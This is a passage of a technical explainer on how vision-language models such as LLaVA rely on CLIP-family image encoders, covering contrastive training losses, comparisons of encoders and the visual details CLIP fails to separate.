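# Dependence of vision-language models on CLIP image encoders, and how encoder flaws reach their answers

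## What does a CLIP image encoder do inside a vision-language model?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. A user can give it a photograph and ask how many people are in it or what a sign says. A language model works on sequences of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, so the image must also be turned into vectors. Most VLMs do this with a second network, the image encoder, though a few designs have no separate encoder. Most open VLMs use the encoder from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI published in 2021, or from a similarly trained model. In a VLM with an encoder, everything the language model receives about the picture comes through that encoder, so the language model can only guess at details the encoder drops.

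The simplest version of this design is LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant). Liu, Li and colleagues built it by connecting a CLIP encoder to the language model Vicuna with one small layer (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The same group soon revised it as LLaVA-1.5 (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Newer models are larger and more complex, but *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents LLaVA as the minimal template for models of this type.

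### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose a user gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a dog and asks, "Is the dog facing left or right?", a question from the test set of *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024). The software first resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder is a Vision Transformer, a type of network that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It uses the transformer, the architecture behind language models, but runs on a sequence of image patches instead of words. LLaVA-1.5 uses the version called ViT-L/14, where L stands for "large" and 14 is the side of a patch in pixels. Since 336 / 14 = 24, the resized photograph divides into 24 rows of 24 patches, 576 in all. Each patch holds 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values each, or 588 numbers.

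The encoder converts each patch into a vector, adds a second vector that marks the patch's position in the grid, and passes the sequence through 24 layers. In every layer, each patch's vector takes in information from the others, so the output for a patch on the dog's muzzle also contains some information about the rest of the dog. The encoder outputs 576 vectors, called patch tokens. The number depends only on the image size and patch size, so CLIP's 224-pixel version of the same network produces 16 × 16 = 256 tokens whatever the image shows.

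These vectors differ in length from the language model's word vectors, and they played no part in its training. A connector bridges the gap. In LLaVA-1.5 it is a network of two layers, which turns the encoder's output $z_k$ for patch $k$ into a vector $h_k$ of the right length:

$$h_k = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 z_k)$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of learned weights (the formula leaves out constant terms), and GELU is a smooth function applied to each number between the two layers. The first LLaVA used a single matrix, $h_k = W z_k$. In both versions, the connector processes each patch separately and cannot restore information missing from $z_k$.

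The program then joins the 576 converted vectors to the word vectors of the question, and the language model processes them as one sequence. It produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For an answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_L$, the probability is

$$p(a_1,\dots,a_L \mid I, Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(a_i \mid I, Q, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

where $I$ is the image in the form of its converted vectors, $Q$ is the question and $\theta$ stands for the model's trainable weights. For short replies the builders of LLaVA-1.5 add a sentence to the question that asks for a single word or phrase, and the model puts out "Left" or "Right".

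The encoder processes the image without using the question, so its output for this photograph is the same whether the user asks about the dog's direction or the colour of the grass. Only the language model selects what is relevant to the question.

Training has two stages, and the encoder's weights stay as OpenAI published them in both. The first stage changes only the connector's weights, so that the language model can produce an image's caption from the converted vectors. The second uses examples of instructions and answers to train both the connector and the language model. LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 image-caption pairs in the first stage and 665,000 examples in the second. Liu and colleagues report that the stages took about 6 and 20 hours on eight A100 processors.

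### How CLIP learns from captions

Those published weights come from training the encoder to match images with text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for text that contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 image-text pairs per query. They then trained an image encoder and a text encoder from scratch. Each encoder produces one vector per item, and training aims to give an image and its own caption similar vectors.

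Training proceeds in batches of $N$ image-caption pairs. Let $x_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $y_j$ the vector of caption $j$, both scaled to length 1. Their dot product $x_i \cdot y_j$ is then the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The contrastive loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right]$$

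The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$ among all $N$ captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption $i$ among all $N$ images. The learned positive scale $t$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Radford and colleagues start it at about 14 (the paper gives its inverse, 0.07) and cap it at 100 to keep training stable.

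Each batch contains $N$ = 32,768 images and their captions, which makes about 1.07 billion possible pairings, of which 32,768 are right. A model with no information gives the right caption a probability of 1 in 32,768, for a loss of $\log N \approx 10.4$, which training then reduces. For the dog photograph, "a dog on a lawn" must score higher than 32,767 other captions, nearly all of which describe something else. Recording the dog's direction lowers the loss only where direction helps to tell captions apart. Training therefore doesn't guarantee that the encoder keeps the direction, although it may, since a network can keep information that its loss never rewards.

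Radford and colleagues trained CLIP by matching images with captions because this was more efficient than predicting the captions. Their first network predicted the caption word by word. It learned to recognise the object classes of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words occur. Replacing prediction with matching brought a further fourfold gain in efficiency. The CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 had one more round of training at 336 pixels after the main run at lower resolution.

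SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, keeps the exercise and changes the loss. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat every one of the $N \times N$ pairings as a separate yes-or-no question, whether this caption belongs to this image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SigLIP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\,x_i\cdot y_j + b)\big), \qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

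The label $z_{ij}$ is 1 when image $i$ and caption $j$ belong together and −1 otherwise, $t$ is again a learned scale, and $b$ is a learned constant. (The paper's printed equation gives $b$ the opposite sign, but its pseudocode and *BiCLIP* (2026) use the sign shown here.) The equation includes $b$ because wrong pairings vastly outnumber right ones. It starts at −10, so a pairing with similarity 0 begins with a match probability of about 1 in 22,000, close to the true rate of right pairings in a large batch.

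CLIP's loss compares each image with every caption in the batch, and it needs all of those similarities before it can compute a single probability. SigLIP also learns about images from whether a caption fits, but its sigmoid loss scores each image-caption pair separately, so processors can work through the batch in pieces and use less memory. With four chips, Zhai and colleagues fitted 4,096 pairs per batch, where a CLIP model allowed 2,048. The sigmoid loss gave better results than CLIP's at batch sizes below about 16,000. The gap closed at larger sizes, and neither loss gained much beyond about 32,000.

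The CLIP family consists of image encoders trained by image-caption matching, among them OpenAI's CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2, EVA-CLIP, MetaCLIP and DFN. They can differ in weights, training data and size. Those that *Eyes Wide Shut?* compares range from 428 million to just over 5 billion parameters, including the text encoder. The family's boundary has also become less clear, because matching is no longer always the only training task. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sigmoid loss but adds a temporary decoder trained to write captions and locate the regions they describe. For the last fifth of training, it also adds two tasks that use only images.

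### The summary token and the patch tokens

The contrastive loss uses one vector per image, while LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 patch tokens from the same frozen encoder, as *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) points out. The single vector comes from an extra item, written [CLS], that CLIP's Vision Transformer adds to the sequence of patches. This item corresponds to no part of the picture, but it gathers information from all the patches through the layers. Its final vector is the summary token, which becomes the $x_i$ of the contrastive loss after one more learned projection. CLIP on its own uses only this projected vector, for example when sorting photographs by comparing them with phrases such as "a photo of a dog".

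CLIP's training therefore shapes the patch tokens only indirectly. It never compares an individual patch with a caption. A patch's vector affects the loss only to the extent that the summary token uses it in a later layer, so the patch vectors that leave the last layer don't affect the loss at all. This may be why it is not obvious which layer's patch vectors a VLM should use, and Liu and colleagues considered those from both before and after the last layer.

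SigLIP and SigLIP 2 compute their summary vector at the end, as a learned weighted combination of the patch tokens (attention pooling), instead of using a [CLS] token. The training loss therefore affects the final patch vectors more directly. As in CLIP, the pooled vector is compared with text, and a VLM can use the grid of unpooled vectors.

Two images can have almost the same summary vector but different patch tokens, because summarizing 576 vectors in one loses information. Comparing images with captions by cosine similarity tests the summary vector, whereas a VLM's answer to a question depends on the patch tokens and how the connector and language model process them.

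### Frozen encoders, fine-tuned encoders and training without captions

An encoder is frozen when its weights do not change while the VLM is trained. *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (2024) gives stability and a lower risk of overfitting to the first training tasks as the usual reasons for freezing the encoder in LLaVA-1.5. If two VLMs use the same published encoder, keep it frozen, and take its output from the same layer, they receive identical patch tokens for the same preprocessed image, even if their language models differ.

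Other builders fine-tune the encoder. They start from its published weights and train them along with the rest of the VLM, so errors on questions can change how the encoder represents images. One reason to do this is to handle higher-resolution images. CLIP's published Vision Transformers, the type of encoder that LLaVA uses, take images of at most 336 by 336 pixels. According to Liu and colleagues, most earlier attempts to go higher, including Qwen-VL, stretched the encoder's position vectors over a larger grid and adapted its weights in training, which usually requires a large set of image-text pairs. Their own high-resolution variant avoids this by cutting the image into tiles of the size that the encoder already handles and encoding each tile separately. It also includes features from a shrunken copy of the whole image.

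Another option is an encoder trained without captions. In self-supervised training, the training task is derived from the images themselves. The best-known example in this field is Meta's DINOv2. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues argue in *DINOv2* (2023) that captions only approximate what is in an image, so training on them limits what an encoder retains. They trained on 142 million images, chosen from 1.2 billion for their visual similarity to existing curated collections.

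The method uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. Each receives a different crop of the same image and converts its summary token into scores over a long list of learned categories that have no names. A standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities, $p_s$ for the student and $p_t$ for the teacher, and the student's weights change to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum p_t \log p_s$$

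which is smallest when the student's probabilities agree with the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. A second exercise works patch by patch. The training program hides some patches from the student and leaves them visible to the teacher, and at each hidden place the student has to match the teacher's output. Further terms spread the vectors out.

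DINOv2's second training task directly trains the vector for each hidden patch, which CLIP's loss never does. But DINOv2's vectors aren't tied to words, so a VLM that uses them has to learn that link entirely in its own training. Its successor, *DINOv3* (2025), uses a larger model and more data, and adds a step that keeps the patch-level features from degrading over long training. The two tasks that SigLIP 2 adds near the end of its training are of the same type as DINOv2's.

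### Scoring answers and probing vectors

Asking a VLM the dog question is an example of visual question answering (VQA). *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) defined the task as giving an accurate natural-language answer to a natural-language question about an image. The simplest score is the share of questions answered correctly, but on questions with two options it overstates the ability of a model that always answers "left".

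Pair accuracy removes that advantage. The tester takes two images that call for opposite answers, such as one dog facing left and one facing right, asks the model the same question about each, and gives credit only if both answers are right. Random guessing between two options gets both right 25% of the time (½ × ½). A model that gives the same answer to both images scores 50% on single questions and 0% on pairs, so a pair accuracy below 25% indicates that the model tends to treat the two images alike. If 75% of single answers are right, pair accuracy can be anywhere from 50% to 75%. When the test is to match two images with two captions, both matches must likewise be right.

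Either score measures the whole chain from encoder to answer. To examine the encoder alone, researchers use a linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. For the dog's direction, a researcher would collect photographs with known directions, run them through the frozen encoder and fit a simple classifier to the resulting vectors $v$. The classifier computes a weighted sum $w \cdot v + c$, where only $w$ and $c$ are learned, and outputs "left" if the sum is positive and "right" if it is negative. The researcher then tests the classifier on photographs that were not used to fit it.

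If the probe does well, the vectors contain information correlated with direction that a weighted sum can extract, though the language model may not use it. If the probe does badly, the information may be absent, or a weighted sum may be too simple to extract it. The result also depends on the choice of vectors, because a probe on the summary token can fail where a probe on the patch tokens succeeds.

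## Why do builders keep choosing CLIP-family encoders, and which models use them?

Builders of open vision-language models (VLMs) have four main reasons to start from a CLIP-family encoder. Anyone can download the weights, training a comparable encoder is expensive, training on captions has already linked the encoder's vectors to words, and VLMs with caption-trained encoders score higher in most comparisons. The first two reasons also apply to DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder whose weights Meta publishes, so they don't explain why builders prefer the CLIP family. The reasons to prefer it are therefore the link to words and the higher scores, with the clearest advantage in reading text in images.

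### What a builder saves by reusing an encoder

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, put CLIP's training at about 73,000 processor-hours on V100 chips, and SigLIP's at more than 100,000. (They are a different group from LLaVA's builders.) Both training stages of LLaVA-1.5 took only about 208 processor-hours on A100s. The A100 is faster, so the raw ratio of about 350 to 1 overstates the difference. Even so, a team that had to train CLIP before building LLaVA-1.5 would use nearly all its computing time on the encoder.

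Builders can train an encoder with less data and compute, but it is weaker. The same group trained its own small CLIP in three days on four A100s, using 10 million image-caption pairs instead of OpenAI's 400 million. A linear probe on this encoder classified 65.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 79.5% for OpenAI's.

Freezing the encoder also saves memory. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a small Spanish-language cybersecurity model that reads screenshots through a published SigLIP encoder. Its builders keep the encoder frozen by default because they judge that the connector and language model can adapt enough with the data they have. Freezing also halves the memory used on their two A100s for activations, the intermediate results that training must store.

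Large developers can train their own encoders. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares SigLIP 2 with the team's own encoder, Qwen3-ViT, by attaching each to the same 1.7-billion-parameter language model and training each pair on 1.5 trillion tokens. Qwen3-ViT scores 66.1 to SigLIP 2's 58.7 on RealWorldQA, a test with everyday photographs, and leads by about 2 points on three tests with text and diagrams. These are a developer's results for its own product, but they give a reason to move away from the published weights. Qwen3-ViT is still trained partly with the CLIP method, in what the report calls a "CLIP pretraining stage".

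### Comparisons of published encoders

Many builders choose an encoder by trying a few. *VideoLLaMA 3* (2025) compared OpenAI's CLIP, DFN and SigLIP by training the same VLM with each encoder, frozen, on part of its data. It chose SigLIP because it led CLIP by about 1 point on general questions and by about 4 and 6 points on the two tests with charts and documents. But all three encoders learned from captions, so a test like this can't show that the CLIP family is better than the alternatives.

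Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) made a much wider comparison in *Cambrian-1*, attaching 23 image models, one at a time, to the 7-billion-parameter language model Vicuna-1.5. Besides CLIP-family encoders, the models included self-supervised ones and networks trained to outline objects, estimate depth or generate pictures. In the main comparison, they kept the encoder frozen, trained the connector on 1.2 million examples, then trained the connector and language model together on 737,000 more. They sorted the test questions into four groups: general, knowledge, chart-and-text, and "vision-centric" questions, such as how many objects a picture shows or which of two is closer to the camera.

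Caption-trained encoders did better than those trained without captions in all four groups of questions, with the largest lead on charts and text. SigLIP ranked first overall and OpenAI's CLIP sixth. DINOv2, the best encoder trained without captions, ranked behind nine caption-trained encoders overall but would rank fifth on the vision-centric questions alone.

It is hard to tell from these results what the captions contributed. The caption-trained encoders had learned from 400 million to 10 billion images, and DINOv2 from 142 million. Tong and colleagues suspect that the kind of image matters too, because web collections include many images containing text, while self-supervised encoders learn mostly from natural photographs. Image size also varied between encoders, from 224 to 1,024 pixels on a side, and larger images helped on charts. Some of the tests hardly measure the encoder. On four,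 including the widely used exam-style test MMMU, the models lost less than 5 points on average when they had to answer without the image.

CLIP's lead over DINOv2 also depended on how much training followed. Tong and colleagues repeated their comparison of OpenAI's CLIP and DINOv2 with 5 million instruction examples instead of 737,000, and let the encoders' weights change. The DINOv2 model then matched the CLIP model on vision-centric questions and narrowed the gap on knowledge questions. In their other experiments, unfreezing did little for self-supervised encoders on charts and text. A caption-trained encoder thus seems to help most when a team has little data and keeps the encoder frozen, though its advantage on text lasts longer.

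### The same images with and without captions

To separate the effect of captions from that of data, Liu and colleagues trained one encoder with CLIP's method and another with DINO's. DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2 and also learns from images alone. Both encoders were Vision Transformers of the same size, smaller than the one in LLaVA. Liu and colleagues trained both on the same 10 million web images, with 20 passes at 224 by 224 pixels, but used the captions only for CLIP.

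CLIP and DINO scored about the same on ordinary object classes, with 65.8% and 66.4% in a linear probe on ImageNet. CLIP was better at telling similar things apart, scoring 74.7% to DINO's 54.1% on car models and 52.3% to 43.0% on bird species. Liu and colleagues then built a LLaVA-1.5 model on each encoder, trained both LLaVA models identically, and tested them on multiple-choice questions from 20 VQA datasets.

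| Type of question | With CLIP (% correct) | With DINO (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| General | 46.2 | 46.0 |
| Reasoning | 41.2 | 41.5 |
| Documents and charts | 33.2 | 33.1 |
| Reading text in images | 47.5 | 40.0 |

Training on captions made no measurable difference on general questions, so much of CLIP's lead there in *Cambrian-1* is probably due to its larger training set. It raised scores by 7.5 points on questions that require reading text. A likely reason is that web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the title on a book cover. An encoder that registers those words can match images and captions more reliably, so contrastive training favors learning to read them.

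The near-tie on documents and charts is harder to reconcile with *Cambrian-1*, where those questions contributed to the largest gap. Low resolution may explain the near-tie, because both encoders may have failed to read small print, which is barely legible at 224 pixels. The study also used one fortieth as many images as OpenAI did, which is its main stated limitation. The effect of captions could be larger or smaller with billions of images.

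The same study also varied the caption training in two ways. Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's sigmoid loss changed the average over all questions from 41.4% to 40.8%. If the loss also makes little difference at larger scale, SigLIP's better results elsewhere come from its data, size or resolution, not its loss. The second variation replaced the text encoder that CLIP trains alongside the image encoder with a frozen Vicuna-7B, a language model from the same family as the one in LLaVA-1.5. The average fell slightly, to 40.5%.

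### 210 models from 70 encoders

The largest comparison so far is *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, October 2026). They paired each of 70 image encoders with each of three small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM2-1.7B. They trained all 210 resulting VLMs using LLaVA-1.5's data and two-stage method, with the encoder frozen. Each model's score is its average over eleven tests, which cover general and exam-style questions, charts, documents, text in photographs, object hallucination and caption writing.

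The eleven highest-scoring of the 210 VLMs all use SigLIP 2 encoders. The best one scores 54.97 and combines Qwen2.5 with a SigLIP 2 encoder at 512 pixels. SigLIP 2 also comes first with Qwen3, at 54.56, but with SmolLM2 an encoder from Meta's MetaCLIP 2 scores 45.93 to SigLIP 2's 45.86.

OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels ranks 25th overall with Qwen2.5, 36th with Qwen3 and 108th with SmolLM2. The last rank is so low because nearly every encoder scores lower with SmolLM2. Among the 70 encoders paired with the same language model, CLIP ranks 19th with Qwen2.5, 14th with Qwen3 and 19th with SmolLM2, which is respectable for weights published in 2021. The best SigLIP 2 encoder beats it by 5 to 7 points, depending on the language model. Part of that lead comes from larger input images, since a SigLIP 2 encoder with the same patch size and 224-pixel input leads CLIP by only 1 to 3 points.

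The individual tests show where the differences arise. These are results with Qwen2.5 for five encoders, two of them trained without captions:

| Encoder | Average of 11 tests | Text in photographs (TextVQA) | Documents (DocVQA) | Objects and relations (GQA) | Is the object there? (POPE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 So400m/16, 512 pixels | 54.97 | 47.79 | 26.22 | 55.49 | 84.91 |
| SigLIP 2 So400m/14, 224 pixels | 53.02 | 37.55 | 15.73 | 52.24 | 89.41 |
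| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | 49.76 | 32.56 | 14.17 | 51.32 | 89.18 |
| Pixio ViT-L/16 (no captions) | 45.95 | 11.23 | 8.26 | 53.96 | 90.08 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 (no captions) | 44.42 | 10.74 | 7.81 | 50.61 | 88.81 |

Pixio, which learns by reconstructing images, is the highest-ranked encoder trained without captions, at 47th of the 210. It beats OpenAI's CLIP on GQA and POPE but scores only a third as high on reading text in photographs. That test accounts for about half of the gap between their average scores. In the matched experiment, captions also helped mainly with reading.

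The design may favour caption-trained encoders in several ways. A frozen encoder can't adapt to the language model, and adapting helped DINOv2 in *Cambrian-1*. LLaVA's first training stage teaches the connector to produce captions, which suits encoders already trained on captions. Two of the eleven tests also score caption writing. Finally, caption-trained encoders make up 43 of the 70 candidates, so they had more chances to reach the top.

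Individual ranks mean little. One SigLIP 2 encoder ranks 4th of the 210 with Qwen2.5 (54.47) but 122nd with Qwen3 (39.19). A lower-resolution version of the same encoder does well with both, so the drop seems more likely to come from a training run that went wrong than from a real mismatch between encoder and language model.

### Does the link to words explain the lead?

Tong and colleagues write that builders usually choose CLIP because its vectors are already aligned with language and are easy to adapt to a language model. The benefit of this alignment is less obvious than it sounds, because CLIP's training aligned images with its own text encoder, which a VLM does not use, and the connector still has to learn to convert the vectors for a different language model.

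Yang and colleagues offer some evidence that the alignment carries over. They built their 210 models to test a cheap way of choosing an encoder, which they call RAVEL. It requires no VLM training, only a collection of $n$ images with captions. For each image $i$, the method finds the $k$ most similar other images according to the encoder's patch tokens, a set written $V_i$. For the image's caption, it finds the $k$ most similar other captions according to the language model, $T_i$. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

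$$\text{score} = \frac{|V_1\cap T_1| + |V_2\cap T_2| + \dots + |V_n\cap T_n|}{n\,k}$$

With $k = 100$, a score of 0.3 means that 30 of an image's 100 nearest neighbours also have captions among the 100 nearest to that image's caption. An encoder scores high if it places images close together when the language model places their captions close together.

This score predicts the ranking of the finished VLMs well. Its rank correlation with their average test results is between 0.82 and 0.90 for the three language models, where 1 would be a perfect match. A linear probe on the encoder alone reaches only 0.48 to 0.59. So an encoder that groups images in a similar way to how the language model groups their captions tends to make a better VLM. The correlation doesn't prove the grouping is the cause, since the encoders also differ in size, resolution and training data.

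The agreement is clear only after some processing. Comparing one averaged vector per image gives a correlation of 0.19. Rescaling the vectors so that a few directions with large variation no longer dominate raises it to 0.78, and comparing images patch by patch raises it to 0.85. A connector can learn a similar rescaling, so the agreement may be useful to a VLM even when it isn't apparent in the raw vectors.

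However, using Vicuna as CLIP's text encoder, so that images were matched to Vicuna's text vectors, didn't help. This suggests that a close link to the language model's own vectors isn't CLIP's main advantage. The near-tie between CLIP and DINO on general questions also shows that a connector and a language model can learn to use vectors with no link to words, at least when both encoders are small.

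An image encoder can also gain a connection to language without learning to match images with captions. *Penguin-VL* (2026) starts its encoder from the weights of a text-only language model and then trains it on about 240 million images. In a smaller trial, starting from language-model weights gave an average score of 34.6, compared with 31.3 from random weights, so some prior connection to language seems to help.

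### Degrees of dependence

Two VLMs can both "use SigLIP" and still depend on it to different degrees. One builder may keep the published weights frozen, while another fine-tunes them, so the encoder can come to differ from the original. A developer with enough computing power may instead train a new encoder by caption matching, which shares CLIP's training task but none of its weights. A few models have no caption-trained encoder.

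A model family's name is not enough to tell which of these applies, as Google's Gemma models show. According to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), Gemma 3 uses a SigLIP encoder with 400 million parameters, which stays frozen while Google trains the language model. This encoder takes images of 896 by 896 pixels, so its weights may differ from those of the 384-pixel SigLIP in *VectraYX-Vision-1B*. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists two encoders, with 550 million and 150 million parameters. The larger one produces vectors of length 1,152, as the 384-pixel SigLIP does, but this is not evidence that they share weights. Gemma 4 12B seems to have no separate encoder. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) finds that early and middle layers of its main network do the encoder's work instead.

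*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026), a study of six VLMs, names OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 as the encoder of LLaVA-1.5 and its successor LLaVA-NeXT, and SigLIP as the encoder of Idefics3. LLaVA-NeXT is one of the models whose builders unfroze the encoder, according to *Cambrian-1*.

Sorted by dependence, some open models that researchers released or tested in 2025 and 2026 line up as follows.

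| Dependence on the CLIP family | Model | Image encoder | Described in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-family weights, frozen | Gemma 3 | SigLIP, 400M parameters, 896 pixels | *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* |
| CLIP-family weights, frozen | VectraYX-Vision-1B | SigLIP So400m, 384 pixels | *VectraYX-Vision-1B* |
| CLIP-family weights, trained further | LLaVA-NeXT | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | Zhang; Tong and colleagues |
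| CLIP-family weights, trained further | VideoLLaMA 3 | SigLIP So400m, adapted to varying image sizes | *VideoLLaMA 3* |
| CLIP-family weights, trained further (probably) | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-ViT, apparently based on SigLIP 2 | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| Own weights, contrastive training | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen's own Vision Transformer | Zhang |
| Developer's own encoder, degree uncertain | InternVL3-14B | InternViT, 300M parameters, trained jointly with the language model | *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* |
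| Developer's own encoder, degree uncertain | Gemma 4, sizes with an encoder | 550M or 150M parameters | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| No CLIP-family encoder | Penguin-VL | Encoder started from language-model weights | *Penguin-VL* |
| No CLIP-family encoder | Gemma 4 12B | No separate encoder | *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* |

These models are examples rather than a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate how many VLMs in general rely on CLIP. Researchers have also built models like those in the last group. For example, *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) includes some whose encoder starts from random weights and is trained together with the language model.

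The Qwen models are the hardest to classify, because their encoders change from version to version and accounts of the later ones conflict. The first, Qwen-VL, adapted an existing encoder to larger images. In a survey in *Frontier Vision-Language Models*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) mention a pretrained encoder for Qwen2-VL but don't specify who pretrained it. Zhang describes the encoders of both Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL as "natively trained" but also counts them among contrastively pretrained encoders. Together, these descriptions would mean that the encoders have new weights but the same kind of training as CLIP's.

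For Qwen3-VL, "natively trained" is probably too strong. The Qwen team's report compares Qwen3-ViT with "the original SigLIP-2", which suggests that Qwen3-ViT is a further-trained version of SigLIP-2. Their similar scores weakly support this reading. When the two encoders classify images by comparing them with text, without a language model, they differ by less than 2 points on each of six standard tests. The support is weak because similar training could also produce similar scores.

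Developers can also share an encoder's design without sharing its weights. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes a Korean model that uses the encoder architecture of Qwen2.5-VL. Its developers train the encoder throughout so that it learns Korean material, so the finished encoder would differ from Qwen's even if it started from Qwen's weights.

Outsiders can't tell whether the largest commercial models, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, contain a caption-trained encoder, or whose weights it started from, because their architectures are unpublished. The survey by Li and colleagues, updated through 2026, lists the models' parameter counts as undisclosed. It classes their recent versions as "native" multimodal models, meaning that the developer trains one main network on text and images together from early on. A native model may or may not have a separate image encoder.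 The survey also classes Gemma 4 as native, and some Gemma 4 models have a separate encoder while the 12B model apparently does not.

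## Which visual differences does CLIP fail to separate?

When tested without a language model attached, CLIP-family models often fail to separate photographs that people can easily tell apart. They do best on colour and worst on which way something faces, how objects are placed, whether a small feature is present and what a piece of text says. The training task may explain these gaps, because a model can match most images to their captions without recording such details.

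### Why caption matching can ignore detail

A batch of four images shows how little the contrastive loss rewards detail. Suppose one image shows a dog facing left, with the caption "a dog facing left on a lawn". The other three captions describe a car, a cake and a bridge. The score of an image with a caption is their similarity multiplied by the learned scale $t$. If the dog image scores 10 with its own caption and 0 with the others, its image-to-caption term in the loss is

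$$-\log\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+3e^{0}} \approx 0.0001$$

The word "dog" was enough to pick the right caption. Learning the direction as well could lower the loss by 0.0001 at most.

Now replace the cake and its caption with a second dog and "a dog facing right on a lawn". If the model ignores direction, this caption also scores 10 with the first image, and the term becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{10}}{2e^{10}+2e^{0}} \approx 0.69$$

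The model now can't separate two captions, which only the direction distinguishes. If it learned enough about direction to lower the wrong caption's score to 5, the loss would fall to about 0.007.

The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is just as lopsided. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, work this out for a finished CLIP model that receives further training with the same loss. The push away from a wrong caption is proportional to the probability $p$ that the model gives it, and

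$$p \le e^{-t\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap in similarity between the right caption and the wrong one. In the batch with two dogs, $p$ is about 0.00002 for the car caption and 0.5 for the second dog caption, so the second dog pushes about 22,000 times as hard. The scale matters too. For a gap of 0.1, the limit on $p$ is 0.25 at CLIP's starting scale of 14 but 0.00005 at its maximum of 100. As the scale rises, training concentrates on the captions that the model still confuses, provided the batch contains some.

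CLIP's real batches have 32,767 wrong captions per image instead of three. With the same gap in scores, these captions together produce a loss of about 0.9, so the model can still reduce its loss substantially. But it can achieve most of that reduction by lowering the scores of captions about other subjects. Near-twins like the second dog are rare, and few people who post a photograph of a dog mention which way it faces. SigLIP's loss also penalizes a high score for a near-twin's caption, but near-twins are no more common in its batches.

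### The search for CLIP-blind pairs

This argument predicts that CLIP will miss some details, but not which ones. *Eyes Wide Shut?* looked for them with an automatic search that needs no captions. The search took images from ImageNet and from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images selected for their looks. It encoded each image with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and with a DINOv2 encoder of the same design, then returned pairs whose vectors were close together in CLIP (cosine similarity above 0.95) but much further apart in DINOv2 (below 0.6).

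CLIP-blind pairs are images that look clearly different but have nearly the same CLIP vector. The team reasons that CLIP must have encoded at least one image in each pair ambiguously. They use DINOv2 to measure whether the images look different, because it was trained without captions and tends to keep more visual detail.

The team then inspected the results by eye, noted the differences CLIP had missed in each pair, and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 pairs, which form the MMVP test. Most of the VLMs tested at the time scored below random guessing. Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly on average, so people can see the differences easily.

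The search shows that such failures exist but doesn't measure how common they are, since it keeps only the pairs that CLIP handles worst. It also can't find differences that DINOv2 misses. It compares one vector per image, although a VLM usually receives the patch tokens, which may still differ between the two images.

To sort the failures, the team gave GPT-4 the questions with their answer options and asked for "general patterns that the embedding model struggles with". GPT-4 came back with nine:

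- orientation and direction, such as which way a dog or a duck is facing
- presence of specific features, meaning whether some element is in the image
- state and condition, such as whether a flag is blowing or the ground is wet
- quantity and count
- positional and relational context, meaning where things are relative to each other and their surroundings
- color and appearance
- structural and physical characteristics of objects
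- text and symbols in the image
- viewpoint and perspective, meaning the position from which someone took the photograph

GPT-4's prompt contained only text, without the images or CLIP's vectors. The nine patterns therefore classify the questions people chose to write about the pairs. They are a useful list of weaknesses, but they don't show how often CLIP makes each kind of error.

### Matching pairs to descriptions

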